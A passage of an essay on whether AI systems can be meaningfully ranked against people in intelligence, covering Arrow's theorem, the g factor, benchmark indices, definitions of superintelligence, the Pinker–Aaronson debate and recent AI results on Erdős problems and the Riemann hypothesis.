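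Legg and Hutter report that some critics, such as Bruce Edmonds, have taken the theorem to mean that universal intelligence is impossible, because if every agent has the same average score, none is more intelligent than any other. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their formula, because it gives some environments more weight than others. Chollet similarly argues that the laws of physics make our universe a specialised environment, so the problems we meet in it aren't drawn uniformly from all possible problems. For example, if lights stay as they were 90 per cent of the time, the first program is right nine times out of ten and the second only once.

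People depend heavily on regularities of this kind. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, imagines cutting the optic nerve and reconnecting its million or so fibres in a random order. All the information would still reach the brain, but LeCun thinks even someone who had this done in infancy would never learn to see as well as other people. In an ordinary picture, points close together usually belong to the same object, and the brain's wiring makes use of this. Scrambled pictures would be no harder than normal ones for a program that gave neighbouring points no special role.

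Yampolskiy thinks a machine could escape the theorem by containing many methods and choosing the best one for each problem. That doesn't work if we average over every problem. A program that chooses between several ways of predicting the light still has to make one prediction after each pair of rounds, so it is right for four sequences out of eight. He also suggests that the best existing AI programs, combined into one, may already be smarter than any individual human if we average over all possible problems. An equal average would give the combined program and the person the same score, and nobody has done the calculation needed to compare them by Legg and Hutter's weighted sum.

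So the theorem rules out only equal weighting. Neither it nor the reply that the world is not a uniform draw determines the right weights. We could weight tasks by simplicity, as Legg and Hutter do, or by how often people need them done, and a chess program or a translator would score very differently under the two weightings.

### Letting each task vote

We could also ignore the size of each lead and just count how many tasks each system wins. Suppose three systems get these scores on the insurer's tasks:

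| | Letters | Payments | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 40 |
| C | 40 | 60 | 80 |

A beats B on letters and photographs, B beats C on letters and payments, and C beats A on payments and photographs. If winning on most tasks makes a system more intelligent, then A is more intelligent than B, B than C, and C than A, so no system is the most intelligent.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, treat this as a problem about language. Words such as "healthy" and "democratic" are multidimensional, because whether one person is healthier than another depends on several things, such as the condition of their hearts and joints. D'Ambrosio and Hedden compare combining these dimensions to combining voters' preferences, a problem Kenneth Arrow studied in 1951. In our case, each task corresponds to a voter and each system to a candidate.

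Arrow's theorem concerns rules for turning the results on separate tasks into one overall ranking. It says that no rule can meet all of the following conditions if there are at least three systems and a finite number of tasks:

- The rule uses only the order of the systems on each task, and ignores how far apart they are.
- It always produces a full ranking without cycles.
- It works for any set of results.
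- If one system is better than another on every task, it ranks higher overall.
- The ranking of two systems depends only on their own results, and not on how a third system did.
- No single task always decides the ranking by itself.

The condition about a third system is easy to break by accident. Suppose A beats B on three of five tasks. With one point per win, A leads 3 to 2. Now we add C, which comes last on those three tasks and between B and A on the other two. If a system gets two points for first place and one for second, A has 6 points and B has 7, so adding C has put B ahead of A, even though C loses to B on every task.

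D'Ambrosio and Hedden think it implausible that words like "healthier" are incoherent, so they look for a condition to give up. One option is to allow cycles in the ranking and rank whichever of two systems wins on more tasks above the other. Another is to allow gaps and rank one system above another only when it dominates the other, but this would leave most pairs unranked.

We could instead drop the condition that only the order counts, and average the scores. A, B and C all average 60, so the cycle becomes a three-way tie. But an average makes sense only if a point on one task is comparable with a point on another. Suppose a new way of marking photographs gives the person 90 instead of 60 and the machine 10 instead of 20. The order on that task is the same, but the person now averages 70 and the machine 65. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*,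 consider a harder version of this problem, in which the dimensions of a concept are measured on different types of scale. For example, we might know only the order of the systems on one task but have exact times for another. A mathematical result seems to make it impossible to combine such dimensions, but Hedden and Nebel argue that the result relies on too strict a view of measurement.

If weighted averages are allowed, several will usually fit the meaning of the word equally well. D'Ambrosio and Hedden suggest that this makes comparisons like "healthier" vague. Suppose the machine gradually gets better at photographs while its other scores stay the same. At 20 per cent it is unclear whether the machine is more intelligent than the person, but at 60 per cent it clearly is, because it then dominates. There is no exact score in between at which it becomes more intelligent. D'Ambrosio and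 Hedden lean towards saying that one of the two is always at least as intelligent as the other, though it may be indefinite which. Other philosophers would say that neither is at least as intelligent as the other. Either way, further tests wouldn't settle the question for someone choosing between the person and the machine.

They also consider dropping the condition that the rule must work for any set of results. They argue that someone with extremely high verbal intelligence is unlikely to be extremely poor at spatial reasoning, so we might not need a rule for such a person. Even if that is true of people, it is not a safe assumption about machines, which can be excellent at one task and hopeless at another.

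Arrow's theorem also doesn't settle the case where the number of tasks is infinite, as it is in Legg and Hutter's formula. Samuel Alexander's *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) defines a family of rankings for such cases using ultrafilters. An ultrafilter classifies each set of environments as decisive or not. Any set that contains a decisive set is also decisive, and so is the overlap of any two decisive sets. If we split all the environments into two groups, exactly one group is decisive.

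A ranks at least as high as B if A does at least as well as B throughout some decisive set of environments. This ranking can't contain a cycle like the one above. If A does at least as well as B throughout one decisive set, and B does at least as well as C throughout another, then A does at least as well as C throughout the overlap of the two sets, which is also decisive.

With a finite number of environments, every ultrafilter makes the ranking depend on a single environment. With infinitely many, some ultrafilters avoid this, but then the results from any finite set of environments don't affect the ranking. An agent could therefore do worse than another on every test ever run and still rank above it. Such rankings may help with proofs about intelligence in general, for example on whether more intelligent members always make a more intelligent team, but they can't be worked out by testing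 agents.

### The *g* factor

Psychologists also combine tasks by looking for patterns in people's scores. According to Legg and Hutter, standard intelligence tests all measure roughly the same thing when used correctly, and their scores are stable over time and predict academic performance. People who do well on one kind of question tend to do well on others. From this pattern, psychologists infer a single ability called the *g* factor, where *g* stands for "general". They find it by factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a small number of quantities that could account for the correlations between many scores.

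A single number summarises a set of test scores better when the scores are more strongly correlated. Suppose a large group of people takes three tests, and every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5 (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). In a simple version of the analysis, the best single number captures two-thirds of the variation in the three scores. If the tests were unrelated, it would capture only a third, no more than a single test does.

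A correlation found in one group can disappear or reverse in another. Suppose we test ten pocket calculators and ten translation programs on arithmetic and translation. Every machine that is good at one is useless at the other, so the correlation is strongly negative. This doesn't contradict what psychologists have found about people.

We also have reasons to expect a stronger correlation among people than among machines. All people have the same basic kind of brain, and poor health or a fault in its development could make someone worse at many tasks at once. Most people also go to schools that teach several subjects. But a developer can build a machine for just one task. Legg and Hutter point out that a program could get a respectable IQ score with separate routines for number sequences, shapes and word puzzles, and be almost useless at anything else. We don't have to worry about this with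 a person, so the same score is much better evidence of wider ability in a person than in a machine.

The scores of large language models on different tasks may well correlate, because developers train the models on similar text and more training may improve a model at most tasks together. Researchers could then find a general factor for language models. But it would reflect whatever makes one language model better than another, which need not be what makes one person better than another. So we couldn't use a model's high score on that factor to compare it with a person who had a high *g*.

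Chollet adds that intelligence tests include only tasks that people can do, since a test that everyone fails would be pointless. In one of his examples, people asked to find the longest route through a set of points, instead of the shortest, do worse than one of the simplest methods a program could use. A test designer who wanted to tell people apart might reasonably leave this problem out, but someone comparing people with machines would not have that reason to exclude it.

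### One scale for AI models

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts AI models on a single scale by combining their results on many benchmarks, or standard tests. It relies on item response theory, a method psychologists and examiners use to compare people who have answered different questions. Each model is assigned a number for its ability and each benchmark a number for its difficulty, using the values that best predict the models' benchmark scores.

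In a simple version, a model scores 50 per cent when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. It scores about 73 per cent if its ability is one unit higher, about 88 per cent if two units higher, and about 27 per cent if one unit lower. Suppose an old model has taken only an easy benchmark and scored 50 per cent, while a new model has taken only a hard one and scored 73 per cent. A third model has taken both, scoring 88 per cent on the easy benchmark and 27 per cent on the hard one. The third model is therefore two units above the easy benchmark and one below the hard one, so the benchmarks are three units apart. This puts the new model four units above the old one, although they have no benchmark in common.

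This method is useful because old benchmarks become too easy for new models, and nobody reruns every old model on every new benchmark. But the zero and the size of the units are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius, so a score of 100 wouldn't mean twice the ability of a score of 50. The method also assumes that one number describes each model well enough, which requires the benchmarks to be in roughly the same order of difficulty for every model.

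People may not find the same benchmarks difficult. Suppose that, for AI models, the insurer's tasks have difficulties of 0 for letters, 0.7 for payments and 4.3 for photographs. We can then work out an ability from each score separately:

| | From letters | From payments | From photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Person | 0.4 | 1.1 | 4.7 |

The machine's scores run from 20 to 95, but they fit the scale perfectly because other models also do badly on photographs. The person's scores are all the same, and no single position on the scale fits them. Their score on letters would place them far below the machine, and their score on photographs would place them far above it. The method would still produce a single number for the person, but that number would depend mostly on which tests we used.

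A rise in such an index is therefore good evidence that models are improving on the sort of tests it includes, but it doesn't show when they become better than people. To find that out, we would need to give people the same tests and look at the separate results as well as the total.

### The case against a linear scale

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that any single scale of intelligence is arbitrary. They imagine dividing all mental work into types of task, weighting each type, measuring a system on all of them and combining the results into one number. One way of doing this, "Model X", might give the system an intelligence of 3.56, but there would always be another, "Model Y", that was about as plausible and gave a very different result.

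They define intelligence much as Pinker does, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and stress that there are a huge number of both. People usually measure general intelligence by the goals and environments that suit people. But in most places in the universe, such as the deep sea or the centre of a star, we could achieve almost none of our goals. If we call a language model unintelligent because it fails at something we find easy, then by the same reasoning we are unintelligent because we can't sense electric fields in water, as some dolphins can, or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads.

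Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that "general intelligence" names a single thing, even in people. Seeing what is in a cluttered room and solving a word puzzle both take a great deal of processing, but it isn't clear why they should count as parts of one ability. If we leave vision out, we ignore much of what human brains do, but if we include it, we have to decide how much weight to give it. They follow the psychologist Howard Gardner, who thinks that people have several more specific abilities. This conflicts with Legg and Hutter's summary of the research on intelligence tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument about machines doesn't depend on it, because even if people have a strong *g* factor, we would still have to decide how to weight a machine's abilities.

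Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines abilities far above ours with mistakes that almost nobody would make. An image program may identify thousands of objects correctly and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They argue that such a mistake shows only that the program has a blind spot, though it might show that the program was nowhere near our level if intelligence were a single quantity. People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and nobody concludes from these that people lack general intelligence. If intelligence isn't a single quantity, a high IQ score also doesn't show that a machine can do much besides IQ tests.

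They are right about this, and the insurer's example shows why. A machine that scores 95, 90 and 20 has no single level that we could discover by testing it more carefully. But we can ask about a narrower range of goals. Most people who ask whether machines are becoming more intelligent than people want to know about work that people do or would like done, so they can reasonably leave out the centre of a star. Their answer will be about human concerns, and they should say so, but it can still be true or false. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this by saying that general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments of interest.

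Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, thinks that "more intelligent" should mean the same when we compare two machines as when we compare two people, since otherwise we would be using one term for two concepts. He proposes to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately combined with the ability to benefit from the predictions. This definition would apply to both people and machines, but we would still have to choose weights. If one system is better at predicting the weather and another at predicting what a customer will do next, we have to decide which predictions matter more.

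### Rankings that hold under every reasonable weighting

Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". They don't need a single scale to say this, because a comparison that comes out the same under every plausible weighting doesn't depend on which weighting we choose.

To build a ranking from this idea, we first agree on a range of reasonable weightings, then rank one system above another only if it scores higher under all of them. The result is a partial order, meaning that it can leave some pairs unranked. It never contains a cycle, because if A beats B and B beats C under every weighting, then A also beats C under every weighting.

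Suppose everyone agrees that each of the insurer's three tasks should get at least a fifth of the weight. There are infinitely many such weightings, but we need to check only the three extreme ones, which give one task 60 per cent and the others 20 per cent each. Every other permitted weighting is a mixture of these, so a system that wins under all three wins under the rest. The table adds two systems to the original pair. One is a newer machine that scores 95, 90 and 45, and the other is a program that gets 99 per cent of the payments right and can't do anything else:

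| | Most weight on letters | Most weight on payments | Most weight on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer machine | 84 | 82 | 64 |
| Original machine | 79 | 77 | 49 |
| Person | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Payment program | 19.8 | 59.4 | 19.8 |

The newer machine beats the person under every permitted weighting, although it doesn't dominate because it is still worse at photographs. It also has the higher geometric mean, about 73. The person beats the payment program, although the program is much better at payments. Only the person and the original machine remain unranked, so people who disagree about the weights can still agree about the other five pairs.

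We still have to choose which range of weightings counts as "reasonable", and that choice may be arbitrary. But a range is easier to agree on than a single weighting, and small changes to it often don't affect the result. The newer machine would still beat the person if the range allowed photographs up to 65 per cent of the weight. The person's lead over the payment program is less secure, since giving payments 61 per cent would reverse it. We can report how far the weights would have to move to change each result, and let readers decide whether they would accept such weights.

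The wider the range of weightings we allow, the fewer pairs of systems we can rank. If we allow any weighting, one system ranks above another only if it is at least as good on every task, and Leike and Hutter showed that this never happens when the tasks are all computable environments. If we allow only one weighting, we can rank every pair, but people who reject that weighting have no reason to accept the ranking.

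Adding a task can also change the ranking. Suppose the insurer also needs someone to phone customers, and again gives each of the four tasks at least a fifth of the weight. The person handles 60 per cent of calls well, and the newer machine can't make calls. The machine's total is 65 if letters get as much weight as possible but only 46 if calls do, while the person's is still 60, so this pair becomes unranked too.

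## Whether "far more intelligent than any person" can be given a meaning

We don't need to agree on weights if one system is better than people at nearly everything, because it will score higher under almost any weighting. Two well-known definitions describe such a system. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, as quoted by Wikipedia, defines a superintelligence as a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

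### Filling in the definitions

Good's "all" has to allow for exceptions, because no machine can far surpass a careful child at noughts and crosses. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, allows for them by grading performance separately in each domain. A machine is "strongly superhuman" in a domain if it is better than all humans by a significant margin, and "optimal" if nothing could do better. A superintelligence must be one or the other in every cognitive domain. Bostrom's "virtually all" also allows exceptions. His definition excludes a program that only plays chess, however well it plays, but he doesn't say how many exceptions are allowed or whose interest makes a domain count.

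Good compares the machine with one person at a time, but teams design computers. This affects his best-known argument, that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines because designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine could be better than each engineer alone and still be worse than the team that built it, in which case it might not be able to improve on their work. Good could reply that many copies of the machine would make a team, but we would then have to compare the two teams.

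"Far" and "greatly" are vague too. If the best people score 98 per cent on a test, no machine can score far higher, although it might finish far sooner. To make the claim definite, we could list a hundred kinds of mental work and find the best five specialists in each. We could then call a machine far more intelligent than any person if, on at least 95 of the hundred, it does better work in a day than the five specialists do together in a year. The numbers and the list are arbitrary, and a machine that barely met this standard would fail a slightly stricter one. But the claim is then clear enough to test, and it is surely false at present.

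### An Einstein a thousand times faster

In his 2022 exchange with Aaronson, Pinker argued that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, so there would be no "omnipotent superintelligence", only "better and better gadgets". He saw no reason for anyone to care whether the best automatic driver would also make a good babysitter.

Aaronson replied by imagining a computer that says whatever Albert Einstein would say, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. In a year it would do a thousand years of Einstein's thinking at his peak. If the mind is a kind of computation, as Aaronson assumes, a neuron-by-neuron simulation of Einstein's brain could do this. He also imagined sped-up copies of other people, including the mathematician John von Neumann, Jane Austen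 and Pinker himself, all able to work together. He thought that anyone who agrees this group would soon dominate the world's intellectual life should be willing to call its members superintelligent.

Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". He never came to terms with quantum physics, and his answer to the threat of nuclear war was a world government. A machine that made such proposals in seconds instead of years wouldn't obviously be superintelligent. This is a fair objection if "superintelligent" is used in Bostrom's sense, since a fast Einstein would greatly exceed people in physics but perhaps not in politics. It doesn't affect the narrower claim that a fast Einstein would be far better than any person at physics.

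Pinker also doubted that speed would help much even in physics, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. Suppose a theory consists of yes-or-no choices, and a scientist can only test the combinations one by one. Each extra choice doubles the number of combinations. A scientist who works a thousand times as fast can therefore handle only about ten more choices in the same time, since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. If the ordinary scientist could test every theory with 40 choices in a lifetime, the fast one could test every theory with 50. Faster hardware likewise gives insertion sort only limited help on long lists.

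Pinker called the gain from a thousandfold speed-up a "rounding error" in the time needed to find a correct theory. That is too strong even for a blind search, since a thousand-year search would take one year. But the speed-up would hardly change the complexity of the theories the scientist can reach.

Aaronson's better answer was that Einstein didn't search blindly. The simulation that Aaronson speeds up already has whatever let Einstein reach relativity without trying the alternatives in turn. Aaronson said he built the example this way to avoid assuming anything that might be impossible. If he had imagined a machine with better shortcuts than Einstein's, a sceptic might have denied that such shortcuts exist.

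### Waiting for experiments

Pinker's other argument about speed was that theories need evidence. Particle accelerator experiments and clinical trials would still take just as long, so speeding up scientists' thinking a thousandfold wouldn't speed up science by as much.

The benefit of faster thinking depends on what share of a project is spent thinking. Suppose a project takes ten years, half of it thought and half experiment, and the two cannot overlap. If the scientists think a thousand times faster, the thinking takes less than two days, but the experiments still take five years, so the project finishes only twice as fast. If thinking took up 99 per cent of the time, the project would take about 40 days, which is roughly 90 times as fast. Pure mathematics may need no experiments, in which case the whole project could go a thousand times faster.

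Mateus Araújo, a commenter on the blog, pointed out that the evidence for a theory is sometimes available long before the theory. He dated the physics that Einstein needed for special relativity to 1862, so a fast enough thinker could have developed the theory 43 years earlier. But that thinker could not have used the same evidence to work out whether a new drug is safe.

So Pinker is right that science as a whole wouldn't go a thousand times faster. But Aaronson claimed only that the machine would do some things far better than any person, and it could still do that even if it had to wait for the same experiments as everyone else.

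### What Einstein would do with the extra time

The example also assumes that Einstein would have kept making discoveries. Aaronson admitted that Einstein might not have come up with much more in a thousand years, though he called this "a radical, non-obvious position".

*Einstein-Years*, a post by a theoretical physicist who blogs as 4gravitons, offers some evidence that more years of a genius's work may not bring more discoveries. Einstein's own life gave us 76 Einstein-years. He spent decades of them on a unified theory of physics without, as far as the blogger knows, making any useful progress. The blogger attributes this to Einstein's background and interests rather than to old age. They suited the problems he solved, but later led him to one he couldn't solve. He might have made no more progress with another thousand years.

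The computer scientist Ernest Davis made a related objection in the comments on the debate. He imagined speeding up a mediocre scientist from 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwinian evolution, which would produce thousands of mediocre papers. Davis argued that Einstein wasn't a thousand times as intelligent as this man, and might not even have beaten him on an IQ test. He concluded that speed has little to do with genius. He accepted that a fast Einstein would have produced the great papers of 1905 within a day and general relativity within a week, but thought nobody could say how much more he would have done after that.

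Davis's example of the scientist shows that speed isn't enough, but his own estimate for Einstein suggests that speed is useful to someone who already has good ideas. Someone who produced relativity within a week would be far better at physics than any person who has ever lived, even if he then spent a thousand years on a mistake.

Both objections are weaker against a group. *Einstein-Years* grants that one man working for a century would never have produced the Standard Model, the current theory of particles and forces, but many physicists working for a century did. A simulated population of scientists could keep producing new geniuses suited to new problems. Bostrom calls this collective superintelligence, which the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* explains as a system of many smaller intellects that vastly outstrips any current system across many very general domains.

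Davis was unimpressed by the group. He wrote that if we filmed all of human history and played it back a thousand times as fast, everything would happen a thousand times as fast, and asked, "So what?" He also thought that writing a novel takes a lifetime of experience. A fast Jane Austen might have written *Pride and Prejudice* in a few minutes, but her next book might not have been *Emma*.

In reply, Aaronson imagined a jury of literary scholars who had grown up in a library without Austen's novels. The machine writes *Pride and Prejudice*, *Emma* and a thousand other novels, and the scholars, who don't know which ones Austen wrote, judge the others to be as good as hers or better. This answers the complaint that we couldn't say what the machine had achieved, but not Davis's doubt that the novels would be any good, which nobody can settle without the machine.

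Aaronson suspected that some of their disagreement was only about words. He didn't much care whether Davis called the fast community superintelligent, as long as Davis accepted that it might one day exist. Davis said the label mattered because it encourages people to think of intelligence as one quantity that exceptional people have a lot of. He saw little reason to think that Austen and the mathematician Ramanujan were exceptional in the same way. This is a good reason not to infer one ability from another. But if the community contains both of them, we can credit it with both abilities without assuming that the abilities have a common source.

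### Recognisable or possible

Sarah Constantin, a friend of Aaronson's, noted that Pinker himself defends the *g* factor, the general ability that psychologists infer from people's test scores. She asked why it wouldn't make sense to extend *g* some way beyond the highest human level.

Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* includes Pinker's answer, which compares *g* to a consumer magazine's overall rating for cars. A car with a better engine will often have a better sound system too, so the rating is useful to buyers. But it doesn't explain how engines work, and nobody could design a "supervehicle" by extending it. Pinker added that if superintelligence meant an enormous IQ score, it would have arrived in the 1970s, when a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person.

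He is right about IQ scores, but neither Good nor Bostrom mentions *g*. Both require high performance on the tasks themselves, and the 1970s program that could recall digits would fail nearly all of them.

Pinker then explained that by calling superintelligence incoherent he meant it wasn't "physically realizable", although people could define it and would even recognise it if they saw it. He compared it to Superman's powers. Anyone can list flight, X-ray vision and great strength, but no single kind of body provides them all, and steroids won't produce them just because they make athletes stronger.

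Aaronson thought this was a big change of position. By "coherent" he meant that we could recognise the thing if we saw it. Unlike a square circle, a perpetual motion machine is coherent in that sense, even though it is impossible. He had understood Pinker to be denying that anyone could recognise a superintelligence.

Aaronson wins this exchange, because Pinker began by calling general intelligence meaningless, and something people would recognise can't be meaningless. But Pinker was right that recognition is a poor test of coherence. He joked that he would recognise a square circle by its four equal sides and its points all equally far from the centre. Aaronson conceded that one could treat the square circle as a clear concept that nothing can fit. This seems the better description, as it was for the task that Turing proved no computer can do perfectly.

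The comparison with Superman is a fair objection to the prediction that making today's programs larger will improve every ability together, because we can reasonably ask why one change would do that. But Bostrom's definition covers only results, so a machine with a thousand unrelated parts, each good at something different, would meet it as well as a machine with one brilliant method.

That leaves the question of whether such a machine is possible. Aaronson pointed out that the birth canal, the brain's energy use and our need to move about limited the size of the human brain, and that evolution never selected our ancestors for algebraic number theory. It would be surprising if people were as good at such subjects as anything could be. Pinker replied that possible machines often don't get built. In the 1960s people expected nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners, which are physically possible but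 would be very difficult to make and hardly worth having. He also asked what we would gain by building one machine that could do everything a person can. Aaronson compared him to a nineteenth-century sceptic who sees no benefit in a single device that plays music, orders food and does difficult sums.

By the end they were disagreeing about engineering and economics. Aaronson said the remaining question was how much pure intellectual ability can change the world. He expected an uncontrolled experiment to test this, and suggested looking at the results in ten years.

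### Trade-offs and limits

The technology writer Kevin Kelly had made several of Pinker's points earlier, in the Wired essay *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017). He wrote that intelligence has many dimensions, "so 'smarter than humans' is a meaningless concept". He observed that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, and that a squirrel remembers where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do.

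The conclusion doesn't follow, because a system that is better than a person on every dimension is better overall, even if the dimensions can't be combined into a single score. Kelly himself predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better", and that prediction makes sense only if the claim that one entity will do so also makes sense.

He predicts this because engineers always face trade-offs. A Swiss army knife does many things but none of them as well as a specialised tool. This is a good argument that a general machine won't outperform every specialised machine of the same cost. But to be superintelligent, a machine has to outperform people, which may be much easier. A phone can beat everyone at both chess and arithmetic, although a larger computer would play better chess.

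Kelly also asked how we know that people aren't already at the limit of intelligence. We know they aren't in chess, because programs play far better than the best human. We don't know this for many other abilities, and a small improvement in each wouldn't be enough for Good or Bostrom, who require a large one. Kelly claimed that nothing in the physical world is infinite, but a machine can be far more intelligent than people without being infinitely intelligent.

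Some critics have tried to get a firmer limit from computational complexity theory, which studies how the work a problem requires grows with its size. Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies to them. One critic, the writer Ramez Naam, supposed that the work needed to design an intelligence grows with the square of its level. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself, because the square root of 2 is 1.41, about 70 per cent of 2.

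But this seems to give the AI much less time than the team had. Suppose the team does one unit of work a month. A level-2 design takes four units, so the team needs four months. In the same four months, the AI does eight units, which is enough for a level of about 2.8. A successor with another four months would reach about 3.4, and the levels would gradually approach 4. So Naam is right that there is no runaway growth if time and computing power stay fixed. But a system four times as good at design as the whole original team would still be far better at it than any person.

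More generally, Gwern argues that proofs of difficulty usually concern exact answers in the worst case. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> trips, and no known method is sure to find the shortest one quickly on every long list. Yet by 2007 programs had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible, which nobody could do by hand. The same mathematical limits presumably apply to brains, as Aaronson says in a passage that Gwern quotes, so machines would only need better rules of thumb than ours to beat us.

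None of this shows that anyone will build a superintelligence. Gwern shows only that the known limits on computation leave room for one.

### A proof that no machine can be superhuman

Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, offers a game-theoretic proof of impossibility. He considers two-player games in which both players can see every move. To make the comparison fair, the human and the AI play each game in both roles. One outperforms the other if its expected payoff is higher however many times they repeat the contest. Ismail defines a superhuman AI as one that outperforms the human in at least one game, is never outperformed in any, and never plays in a way that experts on the game would judge below average.

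Ismail proves that there can be no such AI if three assumptions hold. "Access" means that the human may read and copy the AI's program, and so knows its strategy. "Rationality" means that the human always makes the best reply to that strategy. "Freedom of the Mind" means that the AI may not copy the human's brain to predict what he will do.

The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue while the prize grows. In a game with ten turns, whoever stops on turn 1 gets £2 and the other player gets nothing. Both amounts rise by £1 each turn, reaching £11 and £9 on turn 10. If nobody stops, the player with the last turn gets £10 and the other gets £12.

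On turn 10, a player gets £11 by stopping and £10 by continuing, so it is better to stop. The player on turn 9 can foresee this and should stop for £10, because waiting would leave him with £9. The same reasoning applies on every earlier turn, so two players who reason this way stop at once and share £2. In experiments, however, most people continue for several turns and earn much more.

An AI that stops at once therefore does worse than the average person, so it isn't superhuman by Ismail's definition. If it plans to stop later, say on turn 7, the human can read the plan and stop on turn 6. He gets £7 and the AI gets £5. He does the same when they swap roles, so he outperforms the AI, and it isn't superhuman in that case either. In the proof, an AI that chooses at random also counts as below average if it stops on the first turn more than three-quarters of the time.

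The human wins here because he knows the AI's plan and the AI doesn't know his. If the AI knew his plan instead, it could stop one turn before him. Anyone could beat a world champion at rock, paper, scissors if told her next move, but that wouldn't make them a better player. Ismail accepts that his result fails without any one of the three assumptions. Without Access, for example, the human has to guess when the AI will stop, and may guess wrong.

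The result also depends on requiring that the AI never be outperformed in any game. Bostrom wrote "virtually all", so a superintelligence by his definition could still lose at centipede to an opponent who had read its program. Ismail recommends strict rules on digital copies of human brains, and wide access to AI research. These measures might help people exploit a machine in games like this one, but they wouldn't make people better at physics.

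### Problems that nobody has solved

If a machine were far more intelligent than anyone, people couldn't confirm it by comparing its answers with their own. But some answers are much easier to check than to find. A mathematician may be able to follow a proof she could never have discovered, and a program can check every step of a proof written in the formal language Lean. So one way to look for ability beyond any person's is to set problems that nobody has solved.

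Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a list of them, of which 652 were open in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 problems from the list that Bloom thought important and difficult. Five models each had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. The other four, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

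No mathematicians took the test under these conditions, but they would almost certainly have scored zero, since $300 pays for only a few hours of a professional's time. Astra would therefore probably have beaten every person on this measure, although it failed to solve 97 per cent of the problems. The test can't be used to compare the other four models with people, because both would be at the bottom of the scale.

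Epoch AI also let Astra make further attempts with larger budgets. In all, it solved five of the problems at least once, at a total cost of more than $220,000. It disproved one conjecture in all six attempts and proved another in all four, so those successes weren't luck. It solved two of the others only once in three attempts each. It may also have found proofs that it couldn't finish writing in Lean. An earlier OpenAI model's disproof of another Erdős conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean.

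By 29 October 2026, people or machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. These results are more impressive than Astra's two, but they don't come from a test with a fixed budget. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), who introduce the benchmark in the paper *FrontierMath Erdős*, say such demonstrations fall short of a systematic study of what AI can do. To work out a success rate, we would also need to know how many problems a company tried and what it spent.

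A problem listed as open may already have been solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive, Kevin Weil, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems. As SiliconANGLE (2026) recounts, the model had found existing papers that Bloom didn't know about, and Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". Finding those papers was useful, but it was a different task from solving an open problem.

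The problem may instead have been open because hardly anyone had tried it, as the mathematician Terence Tao warns in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. If a machine solves a problem that has been on the list for 50 years, people may have worked on it throughout that time or for only an afternoon. Bloom's selection reduces this worry but doesn't remove it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

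Nobody can say this about the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with the company's model Claude. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two organisations that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics certified the proof the next day.

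The proof is about 17 million lines long. A Lean check confirms that an argument proves the statement at the top of the file, but it can't confirm that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains. The certifiers therefore compared the statement with the standard one. They also made sure that the proof used no extra assumptions, and several independent programs checked the reasoning (Techno-Science, *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026). The certifiers could recognise a result beyond anything mathematicians had achieved, even though no person yet fully understands the proof.

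It is less clear whose ability the proof demonstrates. Alpöge chose the approach, building on a method from 1969, and worked with Claude for about six weeks. He says that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". The comparison is therefore between a first-rate mathematician working with Claude and everyone who had tried the problem before, and the pair did better. To find out whether Claude alone is better than every mathematician, somebody would have to give it problems of this difficulty without Alpöge's help.

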